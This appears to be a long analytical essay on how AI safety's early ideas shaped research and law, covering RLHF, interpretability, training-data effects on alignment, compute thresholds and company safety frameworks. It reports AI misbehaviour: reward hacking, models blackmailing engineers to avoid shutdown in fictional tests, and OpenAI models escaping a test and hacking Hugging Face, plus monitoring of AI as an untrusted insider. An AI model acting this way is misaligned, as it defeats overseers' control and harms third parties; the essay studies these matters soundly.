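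Orthogonality is the weaker guide to practice because it is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. The assumption that a machine has a fixed goal was even easier to drop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a machine that is unsure what its user wants. For example, its plan might be worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the user decide, and the user stops the plan when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, as long as it stays unsure and expects the user to judge well.

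### From philosophy to machine learning

By the mid-2010s the strongest AI systems were neural networks that learned from data, and nobody wrote a goal into them by hand. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned the older worries into five problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on, mostly using a cleaning robot as the example:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
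- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check everything the robot does.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket to see what happens.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects several of these problems to the earlier writing. Side effects, for instance, go back to the paperclip story, and scalable oversight goes back to the difficulty of supervising something smarter than its supervisors. But researchers could now run experiments on existing systems and find out when they were wrong, which the founders mostly couldn't do.

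A year later Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train a system without writing down its goal. People watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If a reward model gives option A a score of 2 and option B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The main system then learns to get high scores. With about 900 human comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used the same method to turn language models into assistants, including ChatGPT in 2022.

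AI safety's founders often described a machine that follows a badly worded goal to the letter. Training on human feedback changed this worry without removing it. Today's language models are rather good at working out what people mean, but a system trained on people's approval may learn to get it without doing what they want, which is still a form of reward hacking.

By 2020, existential risk from AI, the founders' main concern, had almost disappeared from technical plans. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes in its preface that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed this risk at length. Many researchers still had it in mind, and the preface mentions a large informal literature on it.

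### What was left by 2025

Some of AI safety's early ideas survive in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan keeps the founders' belief that AI could go well beyond human ability, and it prepares for systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. One of its two lines of defence treats the AI as an untrusted insider, whose access a company should limit and whose actions it should monitor.

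They also leave superintelligence for later, along with "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns on the job. They assume that abilities won't jump suddenly without a jump in computing power or research effort, though progress may become very fast. If an AI went from chatbot to replacing all human work in one step, they expect their plan would have missed some major problem. The plan therefore depends on the founders having been wrong about sudden jumps, at least for the systems that companies build next.

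AI safety also no longer focuses only on a single agent. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) contrasts older accounts of a sudden takeover with newer ones in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and politics. He thinks the newer accounts still leave out how people would fight back and neglect social processes including path dependence and lock-in.

Of the early ideas, instrumental convergence has lasted best. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites Bostrom for the design of its test questions, in which the bad answer offers the AI things like self-preservation or more resources. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier fictional tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The theory had predicted roughly this behaviour, although Anthropic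 later found a different explanation for it.

On this evidence, the early framing was influential but not locked in. Most technical researchers had moved to learned systems within a few years of neural networks' first big successes, and they kept the ideas they could test. Yudkowsky has moved far less. According to Roytburg and Miller, he argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction.

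### The split with AI ethics

Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that headlines about catastrophe make the public worry less about present harms, but the early framing could still have divided researchers. AI ethics, which studies problems such as biased decisions, surveillance and unfair treatment of workers, has its own conferences and founders. *Concrete Problems* expressed support for work on fairness, privacy and economic effects but left it to others. This narrower scope made the job manageable, as the limited agenda at Asilomar had done.

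Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword into safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one field. If the same safety and ethics authors had chosen coauthors at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent.

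However, the 83 percent seems to leave out authors whose work mixes safety and ethics, who were 51 percent of the authors and the most likely to collaborate across fields. Safety authors had 73.5 percent of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 percent with other ethics authors. For each collaboration between the fields, there were therefore 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.8 inside safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.1 inside ethics. The overall share is then (2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1), or 83 percent, which matches only if the calculation ignores everyone whose work is mixed.

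Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between safety and ethics fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration is typical of co-author networks. Their better evidence is that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The fields are therefore more separate than random labels would produce, but they are not cut off from each other.

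Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade more than 3,500 safety and ethics papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field, and checked some of the grades themselves. About 95 percent of the papers didn't engage with the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing outright, though only 32 papers in total did so. Someone who writes about facial recognition has little reason to discuss self-improving agents, so the 95 percent figure is hard to interpret without a similar count for two other neighbouring fields.

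Another complaint is that the founders narrowed AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the emphasis on existential risk may keep out people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. The paper reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a field much broader than its reputation. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, which is ordinary engineering.

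This suggests that the founders narrowed the field's image more than its research. But the search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of general machine learning, and the review left out the web forums where the founders' successors do much of their writing. It also stopped in November 2023.

None of these studies can show that the early entrants caused the split. The co-authorship data begin in 2020 and the ethics papers in the text comparison begin in 2018, years after the founders' main writings. The two groups came from different disciplines and worried about different things, so they might have stayed separate regardless of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote.

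### Money, careers and who was free to enter

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and its own research. A newcomer who arrives this way has probably absorbed the founders' priorities before choosing a project. 80,000 Hours, which gives some of that career advice, had warned that stating a view attracts people who already hold it. Still, most young fields recruit through their own members, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare AI safety with another field.

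Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He also said that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. When one funder provides that much of the money, a change in its preferences can end a line of research that nobody has shown to be bad. Good Ventures' share of all AI safety spending is smaller, because AI companies pay their own safety teams and the British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the group that became its AI Safety Institute.

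Defenders of the early entrants answer that others were free to work on the subject but few did. For years most AI researchers thought it premature or slightly embarrassing, so there was hardly anyone to crowd out. This reply is strong for the years before 2014, because critics haven't named a rival programme on the control of advanced AI that lost funding to Yudkowsky's institute.

The reply that anyone could enter the field is weaker for later years. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offered research grants with money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 received one. Many researchers were willing to enter once somebody paid them, and whoever chose the winners had considerable power over the field's direction. A field can also look open and still deter newcomers. When Azoulay and colleagues studied star scientists who had died, they found that outsiders had stayed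 away even from subfields the stars hardly controlled. But the grants did bring new people in, and without the early entrants there would probably have been no grants.

### Methods that researchers revised

AI safety has recently dropped some of its methods remarkably fast, which one would not expect if early choices were hard to abandon.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a neural network. As a language model reads text, it turns each piece into a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. From 2023 many researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders. These rewrite the activations x as a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and then use f to build an approximation x̂ of the original. In the basic version, training minimises

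|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f),

where λ sets how strongly the method favours zeros. The hope was that each non-zero entry would stand for one concept that a person could recognise.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which is only a weighted sum of the activations, detected harmful requests of both kinds almost perfectly. A probe that used one entry from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even its training examples. With about 20 entries, it handled familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

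The team set aside its work on improving sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool, partly because they had helped find errors in its own data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later supplied a likely reason for the disappointing results, which was that researchers had been improving the share of variation explained as a proxy for finding true features. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

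By December 2025 the DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It now prefers methods it can check against a concrete task, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges other researchers to do the same. Many researchers had taken up the old goal by then. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Some of them object to the new direction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work aimed at understanding will die out if every method has to beat a simple baseline on a benchmark. That could become a new kind of crowding out, though it's too early to tell.

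OpenAI changed a more widely used method with GPT-5 in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT. Chat assistants had learned to judge whether a request was harmful, and then to comply or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's new training, which grades the answer instead, so that a model can explain the general principle and leave out the dangerous details.

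OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it first published in 2024. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values and removed much of the detailed advice on style. It argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

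These changes were easy compared with replacing WEP, because each company or team owned its method, could measure the results within months and needed nobody else's agreement. All of them also kept the same way of building AI, which is much harder to replace.

### DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues assume that frontier AI will keep coming from more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. One reason they give, which resembles Arthur's argument, is that the current approach has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and investment. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and companies have bought their equipment and trained their staff for this approach. Switching would strand those assets, so few people will pay to develop a rival while the current approach keeps delivering results. Shah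 and colleagues add that no mature alternative shows comparable promise.

They acknowledge the counterargument that rising costs increase the reward for finding something cheaper. They say that if the assumption failed because progress stalled, the danger would shrink along with the usefulness of their research. If it failed because a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they would have to rethink the approach from the start.

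They are deliberately betting on lock-in because they think it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they want safeguards that a company could add to its existing systems at short notice. They accept that other approaches might give firmer theoretical guarantees but doubt those would be ready in time. TKIP's designers reasoned similarly when they built a stopgap for the Wi-Fi chips people already owned.

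So far the bet looks right, as the leading systems of 2026 still use the same basic recipe. But it also has a drawback. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that many of its research categories concern making deep learning safe, while the search for fundamentally safer ways to build AI has its own category, "safety by design". That search fails the test of the alternative today because it hasn't produced a competitive system. As with nuclear reactors, though, the lack of a mature rival is weak evidence that none is possible. Safety researchers followed the companies into this situation rather than creating it, and a safety team that had prepared for a different kind of AI would have had little to offer when language models arrived.

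### When early writing becomes training data

AI safety could harm its own cause in a way that dietary advice and Wi-Fi encryption couldn't. Language models learn from internet text, including decades of essays and stories about AI that deceives people and seizes power. A model trained on such text might learn to predict that AI will behave that way, and then do the same when it plays the part of an AI assistant. Alex Turner set out this hypothesis in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, and urged companies to act quickly if tests confirmed it.

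Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1 percent invented documents added, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then answered more than 4,000 questions with one good and one bad option. Some of the questions were the basis for the invented documents, and the rest were new ones drawn from textbooks.

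| What the model read about AI | Bad option, questions related to the documents | Bad option, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most AI text removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The last row is the most striking result, and the evidence that hostile-AI text does harm is much weaker. Random guessing would pick the bad option 50 percent of the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent is a change from slightly better than chance to about chance, and it disappeared on the new questions. After all four models received the same further training as assistants, the one trained on extra stories about bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The filter did lower the rate, but it removed films, news and neutral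 discussion as well as safety essays. Tice and colleagues could also afford only one training run for each condition.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a follow-up with a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained it on documents from the same collection, then taught it to reason through maths, coding and other problems. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the expected differences appeared but were smaller. They mostly vanished on more realistic tests, both in conversations and in tasks where the model acted on its own. The model that had read about bad AI even scored higher on one test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI left out its usual safety training, so later safety training wasn't hiding harm from the documents about bad AI.

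Anthropic found stronger signs of an effect in its own models. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail in earlier tests came largely from gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When a model had to act on its own in an unfamiliar dramatic scenario, it behaved as it had learned to expect AI characters to behave, probably from science fiction. It behaved worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Extra training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gave careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests from 22 to about 1 percent.

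There are two different objections to blaming early writers for making AI dangerous. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters far more than the text a model is first trained on, since present-day assistants mostly don't act like film villains. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (a hyperstition is a prediction that brings itself about) objects that the hyperstition theory pressures critics of AI companies to keep quiet. It also argues that if villain stories did make an AI dangerous, the company that trained it on them would be at fault.

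The second objection is persuasive because companies can easily correct whatever harm the early essays do in this way. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* points out that nobody could remove such text from the internet, but a company can filter what it uses. Tice and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding good examples than by filtering, and they kept most of that improvement when they added the examples only near the end of training. Nobody has yet measured how much of the harm comes from the early essays and how much from fiction such as *The Terminator*.

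### What "alignment", "AGI" and "safety" mean

Yudkowsky's first name for the goal was "Friendly AI". The term faded in the mid-2010s, after the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others began to write about "value alignment", so the field was able to replace one of its founding words. The replacement caught on partly because it could mean several things:

- For Christiano, writing in 2018, an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants.
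- Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent.
- In the founders' more ambitious sense, an aligned AI has goals that would be good for humanity as a whole.
- Ethics researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, want to know whose values and interests the objective represents in the first place.

A shop's chatbot that steers customers towards overpriced products, as the shop intended, would be aligned in the first two senses and probably not in the others. If a company announces progress on alignment, readers may therefore credit it with solving the broad problem when it has solved only a narrow one, which is easier to measure and to sell.

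Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus about what researchers are trying to build. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while DeepMind's safety plan is about systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal with several specific ones. They also warn against a field losing variety, citing the decades in which AI researchers neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be misguided.

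Governments have changed their vocabulary faster than researchers have. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies went on testing advanced models.

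## AI safety's early rules: compute thresholds and company safety frameworks

Several American laws give extra duties to developers who train an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. These laws treat such a model as a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable of its time. A cutoff of this kind is called a compute threshold, and 10^26 is the number that matters most in American AI law. Changing a number in a statute usually takes another law.

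### How one number spread

Developers can estimate the count for a language model before they start training it. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25.

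President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order targeted the next generation. The thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce came up with a better definition. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold, but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

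By then California's lawmakers had adopted the same number. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. An early version also covered any later model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. That clause would have still applied as better algorithms reduced the computation needed, but it was vague, and lawmakers dropped it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

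New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same threshold, as do Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses it as one of several tests of a company's size. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, so Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the American one.

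States had a sensible reason to copy the 10^26 threshold, since companies find one definition easier to follow than several. New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's. Each state that adopts the threshold makes it slightly more convenient for the next, a mild form of increasing returns. But adoption doesn't make the number any better supported than it was in 2023. The 5-micrometre boundary for airborne particles spread through official guidelines in much the same way.

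### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

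Training has two main stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. SB 53 counts both, so if Anthropic's figure had covered only pretraining, its models might still have been over the legal threshold. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum comment (backslashN, 2026), reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10^26. Anthropic is therefore probably still a frontier developer under California's law, though many of its models aren't frontier models.

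Simple arithmetic shows why this was likely to happen. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If a result takes 10^26 operations now, then t years later it should take

10^26 / 6^t.

| Years later | Operations for the same result | Fraction of the original |
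|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1/36 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1/216 |

This assumes that the rate stays constant, that it holds for the dangerous abilities a law targets as well as for benchmark scores, and that the developer knows the newest methods. The last assumption is doubtful for most companies, because the leading ones keep many of their methods secret. The result also depends heavily on the rate. With a threefold gain each year, the fraction after three years would be 1/27.

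As training has become more efficient, computing power has also become cheaper, and companies have bought far more of it. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes stricter in one way, because more companies can afford to cross it, and laxer in another, because models below it can do more.

The policy writer Dean Ball predicted much of this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in the spring of 2024. He pointed out that laws for big banks work against an incentive to grow, whereas companies already want to use less computing power because it is a cost, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to. Ball expected that leaving the threshold at around 10^26 would eventually bring much of the AI industry under government oversight. So far the more serious problem, at least at Anthropic, has been that some of the most capable models fall below the threshold.

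### What a first filter is for

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds measure danger badly, but they argue that a law has to start somewhere and that compute is an easy place to start. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. The number is hard to dispute and comes from records that the company keeps anyway. Most importantly, a threshold spares university laboratories and small startups from having to prove that their models are harmless.

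This defence works if something else catches the exceptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after his veto, recommended combining compute with other measures. It also recommended that lawmakers provide a way to update the threshold or replace compute as the measure.

The exceptions mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's new law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident, and Wiener called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the compute threshold, but the law's narrow definition of incidents that companies must report may also be a cause. A loss of control, for example, counts if it causes death or injury, which a hack normally doesn't. A lower threshold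 might therefore have covered the models but not the hack.

### Anthropic's 10^25 and the objection to it

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described the compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

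David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models take. The rule would then cover companies with much less capable systems, and rich laboratories could afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals.

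Four days later, Anthropic's disclosures weakened the first part of this argument. If frontier-advancing Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, then 10^27 is a poor guide to which models are capable. The second part depends on the law's other conditions. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a 10^25 rule with the same condition would exempt most small developers. Without that condition, Sacks would have a point, because a well-funded startup could afford a 10^25 run, though a hobbyist couldn't. An advanced Nvidia chip of the H100 generation performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour, so the run would cost around $14 million.

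But a revenue condition has its own loophole, because a company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything.

A simpler objection applies to both thresholds. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the computing power needed for a given result falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln 6 years, or a little over 15 months. If Ho and colleagues are right, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for only about that much progress. The lower threshold would be a good fix today, but lawmakers would need to lower it again in early 2028.

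### Who is allowed to change it

How much this matters depends on who can move the line, and the rules differ a lot on that.

| Rule | Line | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
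| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The state legislature |
| Proposed California initiative | 10^26, among other tests | A new commission |

The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a decision that becomes law unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. The AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason to change it. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

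California came close to something similar twice. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the Government Operations Agency would have set new thresholds by regulation, and the old definition would have stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" as technology changed, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers removed that power to answer the bill's opponents, as the California Assembly (2025) recorded in September 2025. They also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

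California's Department of Technology must still recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to change them. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that ordinary bills take effect the following January and that a faster one needs a two-thirds vote.

The European arrangement is easier to correct, but the Commission can also more easily raise the compute threshold when companies complain. Whether the arrangement makes anyone safer therefore depends on what the Commission wants.

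It's too early to say that the 10^26 threshold is locked in. It has clearly influenced later laws, and lawmakers wrote a better alternative and then deleted it, but nobody can yet judge whether the threshold will persist. Ball's warning was two and a half years old by December 2026, but it was a prediction, and the first good public evidence that frontier models were falling below the threshold came with that month's disclosures. If California keeps the number through 2027 and 2028 without adding another test, the case for lock-in will be much stronger. Switching shouldn't be expensive, because companies that sell in Europe already have to track a 10^25 threshold. Politics is the bigger obstacle, and it would have been an obstacle whatever number Biden's officials had picked.

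### Did compute bills crowd out technical standards?

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, argued in an exchange with the AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet that safety advocates had pursued bills based on compute and neglected technical standards, meaning agreed methods for testing and securing a model. If he is right, the thresholds did more damage by taking up advocates' effort than by failing to cover some models.

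As an alternative, Ball had urged the government in 2024 to drop compute thresholds as a trigger for regulating models and to speed up voluntary standards through NIST, the agency behind the password guidelines. The gap that Achiam describes also exists. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards, but there are few detailed ones. In November 2026 Moses wrote that frontier models still had no substantive standard to meet before release.

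It's harder to show that the bills caused the gap. A good law could use both a threshold to determine whom it covers and a standard to determine what they have to do. Biden's order, which introduced the 10^26 line, also told NIST to write guidance on testing. Writing legislation and designing tests also require different people. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California. Most of them presumably couldn't have helped much with designing a test for whether a model can assist with a biological attack, which takes biologists and engineers.

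Achiam's complaint is more plausible as a claim about attention than about staff. The fight over SB 1047 took up much of 2024, and a lot of it was about which models the bill would cover. To prove crowding out, someone would have to find a standards project that lost money, staff or official support because of a compute bill.

### Company safety frameworks

While governments were settling on whom to regulate, companies wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first well-known set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on biosafety levels:

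- ASL-1 was for models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above were for later models, and Anthropic left them undefined.

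Each level came with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced those safeguards. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a risk scale from low to critical, and Google DeepMind introduced "critical capability levels" in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains how such frameworks work. A company names in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people who have basic training make and use a biological weapon, and then tests its models for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

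The analogy with biosafety breaks down because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it will handle and can choose a suitable room in advance, whereas an AI developer learns what a model can do only by testing it. Users may later get more out of the model with better prompts or tools. A model can therefore have abilities before anyone has assigned it a safety level.

Companies have revised these frameworks often. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that they were needed. This tightening was probably easier because the company had committed to the stricter level before it had a product to delay. Other changes loosened the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system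 without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping while others pressed ahead would not make anyone safer.

None of this looks like lock-in, because each company could rewrite its own framework whenever it wanted. The frameworks are more like the recombinant DNA rules, except that the biologists had experiments showing that the strict rules were unnecessary. The AI companies changed their frameworks in large part because of competition, which is not evidence of whether a safeguard is needed.

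### From promise to legal duty

Lawmakers then made the frameworks a legal requirement. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded California's SB 53, previously a narrower bill, to require public disclosure from the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as the shared basis of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

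These laws make companies' safety commitments enforceable but let each company decide most of what it commits to. Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In a way, the law penalises ambition, since a company that promises little is less likely to violate its framework.

The voluntary frameworks may have displaced binding rules or prepared the way for them. The argument for displacement is that the frameworks gave politicians a milder option. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models, keep the ability to shut them down and submit to yearly outside audits. SB 53 requires none of these. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The carbon tax experiments suggest that a milder option can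 reduce support for a stricter one.

But that explanation doesn't fit the veto very well. In his message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on size and cost and didn't account for whether a system was used in risky settings. He didn't argue that companies' own frameworks made the law unnecessary. If an early choice by safety advocates helped to sink SB 1047, it was the compute threshold, judging by his message. Even this stronger bill borrowed from the voluntary frameworks, since it was built around a written safety protocol for each company.

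The people who designed the milder approach also defend it as preparation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that acting too soon "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to get around this dilemma by making companies reveal what they know, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. The report adds that California's first decisions, including which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages the risks for years.

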